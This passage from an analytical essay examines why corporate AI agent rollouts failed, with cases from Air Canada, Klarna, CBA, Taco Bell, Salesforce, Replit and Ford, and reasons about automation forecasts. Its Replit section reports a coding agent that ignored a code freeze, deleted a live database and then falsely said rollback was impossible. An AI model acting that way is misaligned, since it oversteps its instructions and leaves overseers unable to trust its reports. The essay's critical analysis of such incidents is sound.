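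Costa's best case spans more than one row. A global bank built an impressive compliance assistant in a weekend, then spent nine months and about \$2 million trying to fit it to the bank's access rules and separate data stores before giving up. A new compliance officer would have received a login with the right permissions on the first day or soon after, but would have needed only one set of permissions. If the assistant had to answer many people, it would have had to withhold different things from each of them, and a bank would be cautious about giving any single employee access to everything. It seems a person could have worked around the scattered data. The access rules seem to be a real constraint at the bank, and they were harder to satisfy because it is difficult to trust an AI system to keep secrets.

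Many of these failures required both messy records and an agent that couldn't cope with them, so fixing either would have prevented the failure. For a company using an agent today, cleaning up the records may well be the cheaper fix, and in that case Costa's advice is good. But later models may not need the same clean-up.

### The productivity J-curve

Another version of the "not the model" argument is that many rollouts that look like failures are just unfinished. A company that adopts an important new technology first has to train people, reorganise the work and fix its data. This takes paid hours away from ordinary output, and the company's accounts mostly record it as a cost rather than an investment, so measured productivity dips. Later, as the new way of working raises output, measured productivity rises above where it began. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson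 named this pattern the *productivity J-curve*.

If the shop spends a share $u$ of its paid hours on redesign, and clerks decide $q$ requests in each remaining hour, its measured productivity is

$$P = (1-u)\,q.$$

Suppose the shop's rollout goes like this:

| Period | Hours spent on redesign | Requests per hour of refund work | Measured requests per paid hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rollout | 0% | 10 | 10.0 |
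| Months 1–6 | 10% | 10 | 9.0 |
| Months 7–12 | 10% | 10.5 | 9.5 |
| Months 13–18 | 5% | 11.5 | 10.9 |
| Months 19–24 | 0% | 12.5 | 12.5 |

At the end of the first year, an accountant would see a loss in both halves and might reasonably recommend stopping. The shop doesn't make up the lost output until the last six months. The figures then make the AI look slightly better than it is, because they include the extra refunds but not the earlier work that made them possible.

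A rollout that never works could look the same in its first year as one that follows the J-curve and later succeeds. This makes the J-curve a convenient theory for anyone selling redesign. BCG (2026), for instance, says that AI needs complementary spending on workflows, skills and processes, and that even companies adopting AI often do it the wrong way. That may be right, but if we explain every disappointing result by saying the company did it wrong or hasn't waited long enough, no result could count against the AI.

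### What financial executives report

The survey by Baslandze and colleagues gives some evidence on whether there is a lag. Between November 2025 and January 2026, they collected nearly 750 responses from financial executives and measured productivity in two ways. They asked directly how much AI had changed output per worker, and they calculated an *implied* gain by subtracting the reported effect of AI on employment from its reported effect on revenue.

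For 2025, executives reported an average gain of 1.8%, but the implied gain was only 0.6%. For 2026, they expected a gain of 3.0% when asked directly, while the implied gain was 1.8%, about the same as the gain they had reported for 2025. This match held in all four sectors the researchers compared. Baslandze and colleagues think the likely reason is that revenue rises about a year after the work improves. DSIT's survey shows a similar gap. Among UK businesses using AI, 56% said their employees had become more productive, but only 12% had seen revenue rise.

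Another possibility is that the executives are too optimistic. The developers in METR's first trial were, and executives see far less of the work than developers do. The 2026 forecasts come from the same people who gave the 2025 estimates, so someone who overrates AI could easily overstate both. However, the survey's regular panel has forecast its own firms' sales growth quite accurately. A third explanation is that firms made real gains and passed them on to customers as lower prices or better service, which wouldn't raise revenue.

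The study also estimates that only about 15% of the gain came from *capital deepening*, meaning more equipment, software and other recorded assets per worker. In the computer boom of the 1990s, investment in information technology contributed about as much to productivity growth as other improvements did. The difference makes sense, since most firms rent AI by subscription. The median firm in the sample planned to spend \$35,000 on AI in 2026, while median revenue was \$46 million.

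This is consistent with the J-curve, which is about training and redesign that accounts mostly leave out, but it doesn't confirm it, because the survey didn't measure the hours staff spent on redesign. The expected dip is also missing, since the average implied gain was already positive in 2025. Any dip ought to show up among firms that invested in AI largely to develop or reorganise their workforce. Their implied gain was 0.2 percentage points lower than that of otherwise similar firms, a difference too small to distinguish from zero in a sample this size.

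Gains in revenue per worker were clearest at firms that wanted AI for new products or reaching customers. Firms that wanted it to cut costs, retrain staff or improve management showed no clear gain. Baslandze and colleagues suggest that those changes take longer. They may be right, but the results so far would look the same if using AI for those purposes didn't work.

The survey supports a lag between perceived gains and revenue, at least in executives' expectations, but gives little support to the full J-curve. If delay is the explanation, the implied gain for 2026 should be near 1.8%. If the implied gain stays around 0.6% while executives keep reporting large gains, optimism becomes the better explanation.

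### Telling a lag from a lasting failure

If rollouts are merely slow, a firm that adopted AI in 2023 should have larger gains in 2026 than a similar firm that adopted it in 2025. If its gains are no larger, waiting longer probably won't help.

This comparison can mislead in two ways. Companies that give up drop out of the group, so the average gain among the remaining early adopters rises even if no individual company improves. To avoid this, researchers would have to include the companies that stopped in the average. The models have also improved so much since 2023 that a company's gains might have grown even without its redesign.

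Improvement in models can help test whether the model or the workflow was at fault, though. Suppose two similar firms get the same new model in 2026, and one has spent three years reorganising while the other is just starting. If the newcomer catches up within a few months, the old models were holding the early adopter back. If the early adopter stays well ahead, the reorganisation was worthwhile, and the people who blame workflow have a strong case.

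Nobody seems to have published this comparison. The closest 2026 figures offer little support for the idea that early adopters are already seeing returns. The Bennett School (2026) at Cambridge University compared UK firms that use AI with firms that don't, and their productivity looked almost identical. But this comparison groups firms that started last month with firms that started three years ago, and the Bank of England's average gain of about 0.5% for UK firms has the same drawback. Both results would look much the same even if a small group of early adopters had begun to pull ahead.

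## Assigning a cause: cases from customer service, ordering and coding

A manager who has just switched off an agent needs to know why that one rollout failed, whereas comparing early and late adopters could show what held firms back in general. One test is to ask whether the rollout would have succeeded if a single factor had been different and everything else the same. If so, that factor was a cause. Lawyers reason the same way when they ask whether a crash would have happened but for the driver's speed.

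The refund agent that costs more than a \$6 clerk, with or without review, fails for more than one reason by this test:

| Single change | Cheapest way to use the agent | Dollars per request |
|---|---|---|
| No change | With review | 6.87 |
| Error rate falls from 12% to 6% | Without review | 4.10 |
| A review costs \$3 instead of \$5 | With review | 4.87 |

Either repair is enough, so unreliability and oversight burden both caused the failure. The shop's three conflicting refund policies may be a third cause. If they produced half of the errors, tidying them up would also bring the cost down to \$4.10. People who blame the model, the checking or the company may all be right, and the shop only has to find the cheapest repair.

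A perfect model would have saved almost any rollout, so the test is useful only for changes that somebody could realistically have made at the time. In this case, fairly small changes would be enough. The agent breaks even if its error rate falls by about a quarter, or if the cost of reviews falls by a little over a sixth. The answer also depends on how people respond to the change. If the error rate halves but the shop keeps reviewing every decision, the agent costs \$6.18 a request and still loses money.

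Sometimes no single repair is enough. If the vendor charged \$4 a request instead of \$0.50, halving the errors would lower the total only to \$7.60, and cheaper reviews would lower it only to \$8.37. Cutting the price back to \$0.50 would return the total to \$6.87, which is still too high. The shop would have to cut the price and fix one of the other problems.

A misaligned incentive could explain why the shop launched the agent. Suppose the customer service department bears only \$20 of each \$60 error. It sees a cost of \$2.90 a request and launches the agent, while the shop as a whole pays \$7.70. If the department had borne the full \$60, it would not have launched. The incentive caused the decision to launch, while the errors and the expensive reviews caused the loss. Correcting the incentive would have prevented the loss, but it would not have made the agent worth using.

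### Who pays for a wrong answer

A whole company can be in that department's position if its customers bear the other \$40. The best-known ruling on this concerns Air Canada. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that passengers could apply for the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket, even if they had already travelled. The page it linked to contradicted this, and Air Canada refused to pay.

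In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. A tribunal in British Columbia disagreed and ordered the airline to pay about C\$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal asked whether Air Canada had taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate and whether Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer, so it didn't need to find out why the chatbot got the policy wrong.

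So the company can be liable whichever technical cause turns out to be right. Rulings like this shift some of the \$40 back onto the company, which gives it more reason to look for the cause. The effect is weak, though, because this was a small-claims tribunal whose decisions don't bind other courts, and few customers will bring a case over a few hundred dollars.

### Klarna's customer service

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, announced in 2024 that its AI agent could do the work of 700 customer service staff. About a year later it was giving more of this work back to people, and its spokesperson told CX Dive that customers should always be able to speak to a human. Chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski said the company had given cost too much weight and quality had fallen, according to Outsource Accelerator's *Klarna reverses AI-only customer service, rehires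 human agents*.

Klarna never withdrew its AI agent, although journalists often cite the company as having replaced people with AI and regretted it. The agent was still handling about two thirds of inquiries when Outsource Accelerator reported the reversal. In November 2025 Siemiatkowski said it was doing the work of more than 853 full-time staff and had saved \$60 million, as GPA's *[Sweden] Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025) reports. That is about \$70,000 per person replaced. If that is a yearly figure, it seems high for outsourced customer service, so the \$60 million may cover a longer period or include other savings.

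Even the rehiring is disputed. CX Dive wrote that Klarna had laid off workers, but in another CX Dive report Siemiatkowski said the company had only stopped using staff employed by outside service companies. Their replacements include Klarna customers who log on to answer questions when they like, much as people drive for Uber. A spokesperson called this "a small test" that didn't signal a reversal, according to Briefly's *As lucrative tech jobs vanish, one company is turning to gig work*. By November 2026 Klarna had announced another agent, a personal assistant that shops for consumers through WhatsApp and iMessage (Klarna, *From returns to restaurant bookings*, 2026).

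Klarna's rollout continued, so the problem that needs explaining is the fall in quality. A better agent would presumably have prevented some of it. But Klarna responded by bringing in people for some conversations and keeping the agent for the rest, which it could have done from the start with the same model. By Siemiatkowski's account, Klarna was judging the service mainly on cost, which is why it hadn't done so. A company that watches only cost won't notice whether the agent solved a customer's problem or the customer gave up, because both cost it equally little.

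Klarna also had a reason to sound impressive, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public, which it did in September 2025. That motive might explain why it advertised the 700 figure so heavily. It doesn't show that the agent lost money, and Klarna has published too little about complaints and repeat contacts for outsiders to tell which conversations went badly.

### Commonwealth Bank's 45 jobs

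In June 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia (CBA) put a "voice bot" on its customer enquiries line. It asked callers what they wanted and passed them to the right specialist (iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*). At the end of July the bank announced that it no longer needed 45 customer service jobs because the bot had cut calls by 2,000 a week (ITPro's *Australia's biggest bank cut staff for AI, then it backtracked*).

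The staff's union said that calls were in fact rising, that the bank was offering overtime, and that team leaders were answering phones. It took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank cancelled the cuts and apologised. It told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". The union's account, *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, reports that management admitted it had not properly considered that an increase in calls would continue for months.

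The statements from the bank and the union don't support later retellings that blame the bot, such as Quartz's (2026) claim that the technology "buckled under the workload" and generated a surge in calls. Even if a bot removes 2,000 calls a week, the total rises by 3,000 if 5,000 more customers call about a problem. The bank could have measured the bot's effect by letting a random tenth of callers skip it and comparing the share of callers in each group who needed a person.

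The bank's own figure doesn't seem to justify cutting 45 jobs anyway. If a call takes ten minutes, 2,000 calls a week take 333 hours, the work of about nine full-time staff. The bank may have been counting other savings, such as shorter calls once the bot had identified the problem. But it had about 220 open frontline jobs in the same division at the time, which suggests it didn't have too many staff.

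If CBA had forecast call volumes soundly, it would have kept the 45 people and the same bot, and nobody would have called the rollout a failure. So a hasty staffing decision caused the reversal, and there is hardly any evidence about how well the bot worked. The union says the bank acted hastily because it was presenting ordinary cost-cutting as innovation, while the bank calls the decision an error. Both accounts fit the facts, and choosing between them would require the bank's internal forecasts from before July.

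CBA kept using AI. In February 2026 it reported that an internal AI tool had answered more than 500,000 questions since July 2024 (CommBank, 2026), though the announcement didn't mention the voice bot. That same month the bank cut 300 jobs and announced an A\$90 million programme to prepare its workforce for AI, according to *Jobs Bloodbath* (Raphael, 2026).

### Drive-through ordering

Engine noise, several people talking at once, and customers who change their minds make drive-through orders harder for an AI agent to take, even though the menu is short and customers say what they want. McDonald's started a trial of AI order-taking with IBM in 2021 and ended it in 2024 after customers complained, according to McGraw Hill's *Keeping Up with the Competition* (2024).

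In 2024, Taco Bell had voice AI in more than 100 drive-throughs, planned to reach hundreds by the end of the year, and expected shorter waits and happier staff (Restaurant Business' *Taco Bell is expanding drive-thru AI to hundreds of restaurants*). By August 2025, it had voice AI in about 500. Customers complained, and pranksters placed enormous orders, including one for 18,000 cups of water. Restaurant Dive reported that Yum Brands, which owns Taco Bell, slowed the rollout to rethink it. McGraw Hill's *Taco Bell Is Having Second Thoughts About AI at the Drive-Thru* (2025) concluded that ordering looked like "a task only people can handle" for the moment.

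Later events counted against that judgement. In 2026 Taco Bell announced a wider partnership with the voice AI company Omilia, whose system it now uses in nearly 900 drive-throughs (Fox Business' *Taco Bell ramps up voice AI use across nearly 900 drive-thrus*).

A limit that sent any order for more than, say, 30 of one item to an employee would have stopped the order for water, even with the same model. An agent that could judge how much water fits in a car would also have stopped it. A teenager on a first shift would have refused the order without a written limit, so by the new-hire test the agent's own weakness was partly responsible. But the limit is so easy to add that leaving it out looks like the more avoidable mistake.

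Ordinary orders were the bigger problem. Intouch Insight, a research company, sent mystery shoppers to three chains in 2025 and recorded how often an employee stepped in. The Next Web's *Taco Bell’s voice AI expansion shows the drive-thru has entered a new phase* gives the rates as 30% at Taco Bell, 33% at Wendy's and 3% at Bojangles. If staff can't tell which 30% of orders will need an employee, someone has to listen to all of them and can't do much else in the meantime.

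The Bojangles result suggests that the task was already feasible in 2025, but the article mostly praises Hi Auto, the company behind Bojangles' system, and the sample is small. The study covered 120 visits, and the percentages match 1, 12 and 13 interventions in 40 visits to each chain. One intervention in 40 visits is compatible with a true rate as high as 13%, which is still below the 17% to 47% range for Taco Bell. The chains also differ in their menus, their customers and perhaps how quickly staff take over. Taco Bell could find out how much of the gap comes from the software by alternating the two systems week by week in the same restaurants.

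In 2025, a Taco Bell executive said the company would coach each restaurant on when to use its voice AI and when staff should "really monitor" it and step in (Briefly's *Taco Bell Reconsiders Voice AI Strategy at the Drive-Through*). This could work without improving the model if the errors cluster at predictable times, such as a noisy Friday night.

This may have made the later expansion possible, but so may a better model or a change of supplier. Yum had also started building its own voice AI with the chip company Nvidia in March 2025. If that system took the order for water, Taco Bell may have solved its problem by relying on Omilia's instead. The expansion also doesn't prove that the agent saves money, because Taco Bell hasn't published intervention rates or labour hours for 2026.

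### Salesforce's missing surveys

The business software company Salesforce sells Agentforce, a system for building AI agents, and uses it in its own customer support. In 2025 chief executive Marc Benioff said he had cut support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 "because I need less heads", according to ChannelNews' *Salesforce Cuts 4,000 Jobs As AI Agents Take Centre Stage*.

Salesforce later changed its message. Holmes and McLaughlin reported in *Salesforce Executives Say Trust in Large Language Models Has Declined* that its executives were telling customers Agentforce sometimes works better when it relies less on language models. Sanjna Parulekar, a senior vice president, said that "all of us were more confident about large language models a year ago" (quoted in Telecomlive's *After laying off 4,000 employees and automating with AI agents*).

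The most concrete example comes from a home security company that told its agent to send customers a satisfaction survey after every interaction, which the agent sometimes failed to do. Salesforce and the company fixed this with a "deterministic trigger", ordinary software that sends the survey whenever an interaction ends. Critics called the fix proof that the agents were unreliable, but Salesforce described it as a deliberate design and denied any retreat, in a statement quoted in *Salesforce disputes reports it cut 4,000 roles over AI* (Bacudo, 2026).

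The two sides disagree less than it seems, because the agent's unreliability and the system's design were both causes. Nobody would have needed the trigger if the agent had always followed the instruction, and the same agent would have done no harm if the designers had used a trigger from the start. The design was easier to fix, since sending a survey after every call requires no judgement. A few lines of code that send it every time would be a better choice than even a model that did so correctly 99.9% of the time.

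The job cuts are harder to assess. Bacudo quotes a spokesperson saying that Salesforce "did not replace 4,000 roles with AI", and that the numbers fell through transfers, unfilled vacancies and people leaving. Support could have shrunk by 4,000 without mass layoffs, but the spokesperson's denial contradicts Benioff, who had credited Agentforce. Salesforce had a commercial interest in both accounts. In 2025 it was promoting Agentforce, and by 2026 it was responding to reports that it had fired people for a product that didn't work.

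Salesforce has also cut the number of agents it uses internally from hundreds to a few that it expects to bring specific benefits. "We chased too much all at once," Andy White, a senior vice president, told Lazzaro for *Agentic AI early adopters have failed, pivoted, and learned these 3 lessons* (2026). Without a list of the dropped agents, nobody outside the company can say how many failed and how many were simply never useful.

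### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with a coding agent from Replit, whose platform lets people make software by describing it. Nine days in, the agent deleted the app's live database of executive contacts, according to an article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a University of Alicante blog post. This happened during a code freeze, when Lemkin had told the agent to change nothing.

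The agent then told Lemkin that rolling back the database wouldn't work. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin recovered the data anyway. Replit's documentation, which The Stack quotes, said that rollbacks also covered database changes, so the agent was wrong about the product it was part of.

When asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking", in a reply quoted by Tom's Hardware. The commands it ran are much better evidence of what went wrong than this reply, which many people repeated as if it were a confession. A language model writes such a sentence as it writes any other, by producing a plausible continuation, and the agent's false statement about the rollback shows how little its account can be trusted.

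An agent that respected the freeze wouldn't have deleted anything. But the deletion would also have been harmless if the agent had been working on a test copy, with no access to live data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible" and announced that the platform would separate test and live databases automatically. Replit also improved its rollbacks and added a mode in which the agent can only plan.

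For a rare but very harmful error, the second cause matters more. Suppose an agent runs 500 commands a day and one in 10,000 is destructive. If the agent has access to live data, its user can expect a disaster about every 20 days. A model ten times as reliable would stretch that to 200 days, while keeping the agent's database separate from the live one would make each of these errors a minor problem. Replit could have separated the databases in 2025 without waiting for a better model. It may have done so late because its customers wanted an app quickly and many of them weren't programmers, who would have insisted on the separation.

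### Changes of course in 2026

Most companies in Sinch's survey had withdrawn a customer-facing agent, but detailed public accounts of withdrawals in 2026 are scarce. Companies more often describe a change of approach. The Washington Times (2026) reported in March that IBM, Salesforce, Google and Meta had added "undisclosed numbers" of workers to help steer their AI services, which is too little information to calculate a failure rate.

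Kim Basile, chief information officer of the technology services company Kyndryl, told Lazzaro that in the first year "we were all about counting agents". She said this didn't give a true picture, so the company switched to looking at whole business processes. Counting agents rewards teams for building them, whether or not anyone needs them. That incentive probably explains why Kyndryl launched some of its agents, but we can learn little from it about how well they worked.

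IBM's human resources system resolved about 94% of requests. Quartz presents the remaining 6%, some of which involved ethical judgement, as a sign of the limits of automation. Quartz also lists IBM among companies that reversed job cuts, partly because IBM plans to triple its entry-level hiring in the United States, but that plan covers every business unit, not just human resources. If the system identifies the 6% and passes them on, it is closer to the refund agent that fails only on multi-parcel orders, and IBM has delegated most of this work successfully.

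Ford's story has changed even more in the retelling. Solis wrote in *Ford Values Human Expertise Over Machines* that Ford "rehired" over 350 veteran engineers after its AI strategy backfired. Rogelberg's fuller account, *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers* (2026), describes hiring over three years, including some engineers from suppliers, and doesn't mention anyone Ford had dismissed because of AI. But Ford did have a quality problem. Its chief operating officer, Kumar Galhotra, said the company had relied more and more on automated quality systems without getting the results it wanted, and by mid-2024 recalls were costing \$4.8 billion a year.

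The veterans reprogrammed the AI tools, ran weekly design reviews and trained junior engineers. Ford rose from tenth to first among mainstream brands in JD Power's survey of new-car quality between 2025 and 2026. It kept its AI, including a vision system that checks parts in 33 plants. Because Ford changed the people, reviews and tools together, nobody can say how much each contributed. But the veterans had to teach the junior engineers as well as reprogram the tools, so Ford seems to have had a shortage of expertise that would have hurt its quality with or without AI. Recalls are still expected to cost it over \$1 billion this year, although Galhotra says these costs lag behind improvements in quality.

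Lazzaro describes a more straightforward success at the mining company Freeport-McMoRan. The company looked for high-volume manual work based on the kinds of data that agents handle well, and chose sales invoices, whose prices vary with the by-products in each load of material. In six months its agents processed about \$500 million of invoices for one product line. The company reports significant savings and plans to extend the system, but it hasn't published the amount saved or the error rate. The error rate should include undercharges, which customers have little reason to report.

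L'Oréal, the cosmetics company, kept its customer service advisers and gave them an AI tool. According to PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026), an adviser used to spend ten minutes clicking through about 15 screens to issue a discount code, and now types a request. Much of that gain could have come from a better menu. Checking the code takes hardly any time, because an adviser can see at once whether it is right.

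### Which cases become public

Most of these failures became known only after an outsider drew attention to them. A union challenged CBA, customers filmed their drive-through orders, Lemkin posted about Replit, and Moffatt went to a tribunal. If an agent at an insurance company misfiles claims for three months and a manager quietly switches it off, nobody outside the company is there to complain. The public cases therefore overrepresent spectacular errors and agents that talk to customers, and include too few back-office agents. An order for 18,000 cups of water attracts more attention than a review process that costs \$5 each time, so the burden of oversight probably causes more failures than these cases suggest.

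Companies also choose which explanation to give. A firm that sells AI has reason to blame the design of the workflow, and one that has angered its customers has reason to talk about empathy. Admissions against a company's interest deserve more weight, so CBA's apology is better evidence than most corporate statements. But CBA's phrase "all relevant business considerations" could cover nearly anything, and admitting a forecasting error can be less embarrassing than admitting a problem with the technology.

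Whether a rollout looks like a failure also depends on when it is reported. Taco Bell's looked like a failure in August 2025 and a slow success a year later. Reporters have less reason to return to a company once its agent has started working.

The hardest problem is that we can't learn what success requires from failures alone. Suppose 80 of 100 rollouts have messy data and 20 have clean data, and a quarter of each group fails. A consultant who studies only the 25 failures will find messy data in 20 of them and may well conclude that it causes 80% of failures, although in this example it makes no difference. To see the mistake, the consultant would have to look at the 75 successes, 60 of which (also 80%) had messy data. Studying only successes creates a similar problem. Freeport-McMoRan, Kyndryl and Salesforce all recommend fewer, more focused agents, which sounds sensible, but Lazzaro interviewed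 companies that ranked highly for their use of agents, and nobody knows how many focused projects failed elsewhere.

The confidence ratings below refer to the cause, not to whether the events happened:

| Case | Most likely cause of the trouble | Confidence | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada, 2022 | Chatbot contradicted the written policy; nobody caught it | Low on why it did so | The chatbot's design, tests and logs |
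| Klarna, 2024–25 | Company judged the service on cost and gave too little weight to quality | Medium | Complaints and repeat contacts by type of question |
| CBA, 2025 | Job cuts based on a poor forecast of calls | High for the reversal, low for anything about the bot | Calls with and without the bot; internal forecasts |
| McDonald's, 2021–24 | Unreliable ordering | Low | Error rates and cost per order |
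| Taco Bell, 2025 | Unreliable ordering, with no limit on absurd orders | Medium | Which system failed; interventions and labour hours in 2026 |
| Salesforce's customer, surveys | Agent skipped a step that ordinary software could do | High | How often it skipped the step |
| Replit, 2025 | Agent ignored a freeze and had access to live data | High | How often agents make such errors on test data |
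| Kyndryl, first year | A target that counted agents | Medium for the launches, low for the results | Value and cost of each agent |
| Ford, before its recovery | Too little expert knowledge in the tools and among staff | Medium | Separate effects of the veterans, the reviews and the new tools |

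## What failed rollouts imply for forecasts of automation

Uncertain as most of these causes are, people already cite failed rollouts in arguments about how soon AI will take over office work. They draw very different conclusions from the same failures:

- Firms want to automate, they tried and they failed, so models are far from replacing workers.
- Firms failed because they were badly organised, so automation will jump once they adapt.
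- The failures involved models that are a year or more old, so they are poor evidence about current ones.

### "Firms tried and failed"

This argument needs three premises:

1. Firms have made serious attempts to automate work.
2. Most of these attempts failed.
3. If models were close to replacing workers, most serious attempts would have succeeded.

Firms have a motive, because wages are one of their largest costs. But executives in the four-country survey used AI for only an hour and a half a week, and some projects were for show. The second premise is roughly right for early 2025 if success means a large and lasting gain. However, the best available figure, 75% of the organisations that ran a pilot, seems to come from about ten organisations. If success means a tool worth its price, the premise is doubtful, since most of the UK public bodies that tried Copilot renewed their licences.

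The third premise is the weakest. Perhaps a quarter to a third of ordinary software projects disappoint even though the technology works, so a failed rollout doesn't by itself show that the model wasn't good enough.

The conclusion is also vague about what "far" means. An agent that reliably does 20-minute tasks is far from reliably doing a three-day project, but if the length of task agents can do doubles every few months, they could reliably do such projects within about two years.

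### How much one failure should move a forecast

Call models *ready* for a kind of work if a well-run firm could delegate that work to them at an acceptable cost. Suppose 70% of rollouts fail even when models are ready, and 95% fail when they aren't. A forecaster who starts with even odds and then learns of one failure should multiply the odds by the ratio of these two rates:

$$\frac{\Pr[\text{not ready}\mid\text{failure}]}{\Pr[\text{ready}\mid\text{failure}]} = \frac{0.50}{0.50}\times\frac{0.95}{0.70}\approx 1.36$$

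Odds of 1.36 to 1 are a probability of 58%, so the failure has raised the forecaster's probability that the models aren't ready by only eight percentage points. If 90% of rollouts failed even with ready models, the same failure would raise that probability to just 51%.

A failure can be much more informative when its cause is known. Suppose model errors cause 10% of rollouts to fail when models are ready and 60% when they aren't, and other problems cause the remaining failures.

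| What the forecaster learns | How often, if models are ready | How often, if they aren't | Chance that they aren't ready, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout failed, cause unknown | 70% | 95% | 58% |
| Rollout failed because of the model's errors | 10% | 60% | 86% |
| Rollout failed for another reason | 60% | 35% | 37% |
| Rollout succeeded | 30% | 5% | 14% |

A rollout that failed for a reason other than model errors is mild evidence that the models are ready, because if they weren't, their errors would probably have ended the rollout first. Forecasters therefore need to know why a rollout failed, so a well-documented case like Replit's should count for more than a survey answer that a project was "abandoned".

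Twenty unexplained failures with unrelated causes would raise the forecaster's probability from 50% to 99.8%. But if all twenty firms had bought the same agent, and it couldn't read old databases, the probability should stay close to 58%, because the other nineteen failures add almost no evidence to the first. Real rollouts fall between these two cases. Many firms use models from the same few developers, and consultants recommend similar designs to all of them. Journalists also retell the same few cases, so a forecaster who has read ten articles about Klarna should still count it as one case.

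In this example, one success outweighs five failures as evidence, so a set of independent rollouts counts against the models only if more than about 85 in every 100 fail. An 80% failure rate would therefore be evidence that the models are good enough. Nobody has measured the rates in the table, and a forecaster with different guesses would get a different threshold. But anyone who argues from a high failure rate should say what rate they would have expected from models that were good enough.

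### "The firms were the problem"

The second argument assumes that organisational problems caused the failures, that firms will fix them, and that little else will then hold automation back.

AI developers are a good test case because they have fewer of the usual organisational problems. OpenAI's researchers know the models well, and Udinmwen reports that the heaviest users run up as much as \$23,000 a day in computing costs for coding agents. Even at OpenAI, the agents fail three quarters of complex inference coding tasks, and the company says people are still central to AI development. So a firm that fixed all its organisational problems should still expect many failures.

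Even if the first two premises were true, the economy's total output wouldn't necessarily jump. Suppose each firm's output rises by 20% on the day it finishes reorganising. If firms finish at different times, spread evenly over ten years, this adds only about two percentage points a year to the growth of total output.

In the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect something like this slope. They compare AI with earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity, whose effects took decades because people and institutions had to change how they worked. Their view doesn't depend on models being weak. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they warned that readers who had moved towards their thesis because GPT-5 disappointed them may not have understood it. By the same reasoning, a rollout supports the thesis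 if it stalled for two years over access rights even though the model worked, but not if it failed because the model kept making mistakes.

Automation could still jump if something let many firms succeed at once. The most likely cause would be a model that passes the new-hire test, because firms could use it before they finished reorganising. A forecast of such a jump therefore depends more on models improving than on firms being ready.

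### "The models were old"

The third argument is right that the evidence is old. The figures from Project NANDA, S&P Global and the Danish employment records all predate July 2025. At the current pace of doubling, a rollout that failed in November 2025 used models with about a tenth of today's time horizon.

Better models would have prevented only some of the failures, but the argument depends on their preventing all of them. A 2026 model would probably take drive-through orders better than the one that frustrated Taco Bell's customers in 2025. It wouldn't have stopped the Commonwealth Bank from misjudging how many calls to expect, or staff from submitting exactly 200 queries a month to meet a target. A forecaster should give an old failure little weight if the model caused it, but almost full weight if the cause was a requirement that a supervisor countersign every payment.

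It also takes a year or so to run a rollout, study it and publish the results, so if models keep improving this fast, every published failure will involve an old model. If people dismiss all of them for that reason, no published failure can count against their view. They could make the view testable by predicting what will happen when a firm repeats the same rollout with a current model. Taco Bell's expansion to nearly 900 drive-throughs is one result in their favour, and METR's second trial with developers is weak evidence in the same direction.

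### How long reliability takes to catch up

A forecaster can also start from the models and estimate how far reliability is behind capability. Under the constant-hazard model, an agent with a 27-hour horizon at 50% success can do tasks of only about 23 minutes at 99%. To reach 99% on 27-hour tasks, its horizon has to grow 69-fold, which takes 6.1 doublings. At the 3.6 months per doubling that Kinniment and colleagues reported, that is 22 months, or roughly September 2028. For any required success rate $q$ and doubling time $D$, the delay is

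$$D\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{1}{\log_2(1/q)}\right).$$

Ord, a researcher at Oxford, made the first version of this estimate in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Horizons were then doubling every seven months, so Ord put the delay at about four years for a 99% success rate, plus two years for each additional nine (99.9%, 99.99% and so on). At the current pace, each additional nine adds one year.

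The estimate depends heavily on the assumption of constant hazard. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave it up after another researcher fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data. The new curve, known as a Weibull distribution, gives the probability of success on a task of length $t$ as

$$\Pr[\text{success}] = 2^{-(t/h)^k},$$

where $h$ is the 50% horizon and $k$ sets how the risk changes with length. Constant hazard corresponds to $k=1$. The estimates for AI agents cluster around 0.6, which makes success less likely on short tasks and more likely on very long ones.

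| Required success rate | Longest task now, $k=1$ | Delay until 27-hour tasks, $k=1$ | Longest task now, $k=0.6$ | Delay until 27-hour tasks, $k=0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 6 months | 4.1 hours | 10 months |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 10 months | 70 minutes | 16 months |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 22 months | 1.4 minutes | 37 months |

The Weibull curve gives an 80% horizon of 4.1 hours, which fits the two to five hours that older models' results suggest, while constant hazard looks too optimistic. This is a reason to take the 37-month figure seriously. But METR's own type of curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, and Ord notes that it puts the 99% horizon about 20 times higher. He concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain.

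Some doublings may also be harder than others. Fithian calculates that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If agents could skip most of the doublings between 2 and 30 minutes, the Weibull delay would fall from 37 months to about 23.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that the curves that give $k=0.6$ can't show that agents get safer the longer they work. If some tasks carry a high constant risk per minute and others a low one, few of the high-risk tasks last long without failing, so the combined curve flattens even though the risk never falls within any task. Repeated runs suggest that tasks differ a lot. In METR's data, an agent's runs at the same task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

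This matters more to a firm than the average delay. The firm could already delegate any kind of 27-hour task that the agent always completes, as long as it can recognise tasks of that kind, as with the consistent refund agent. For the tasks that the agent always fails, the wait could be much longer than 22 months.

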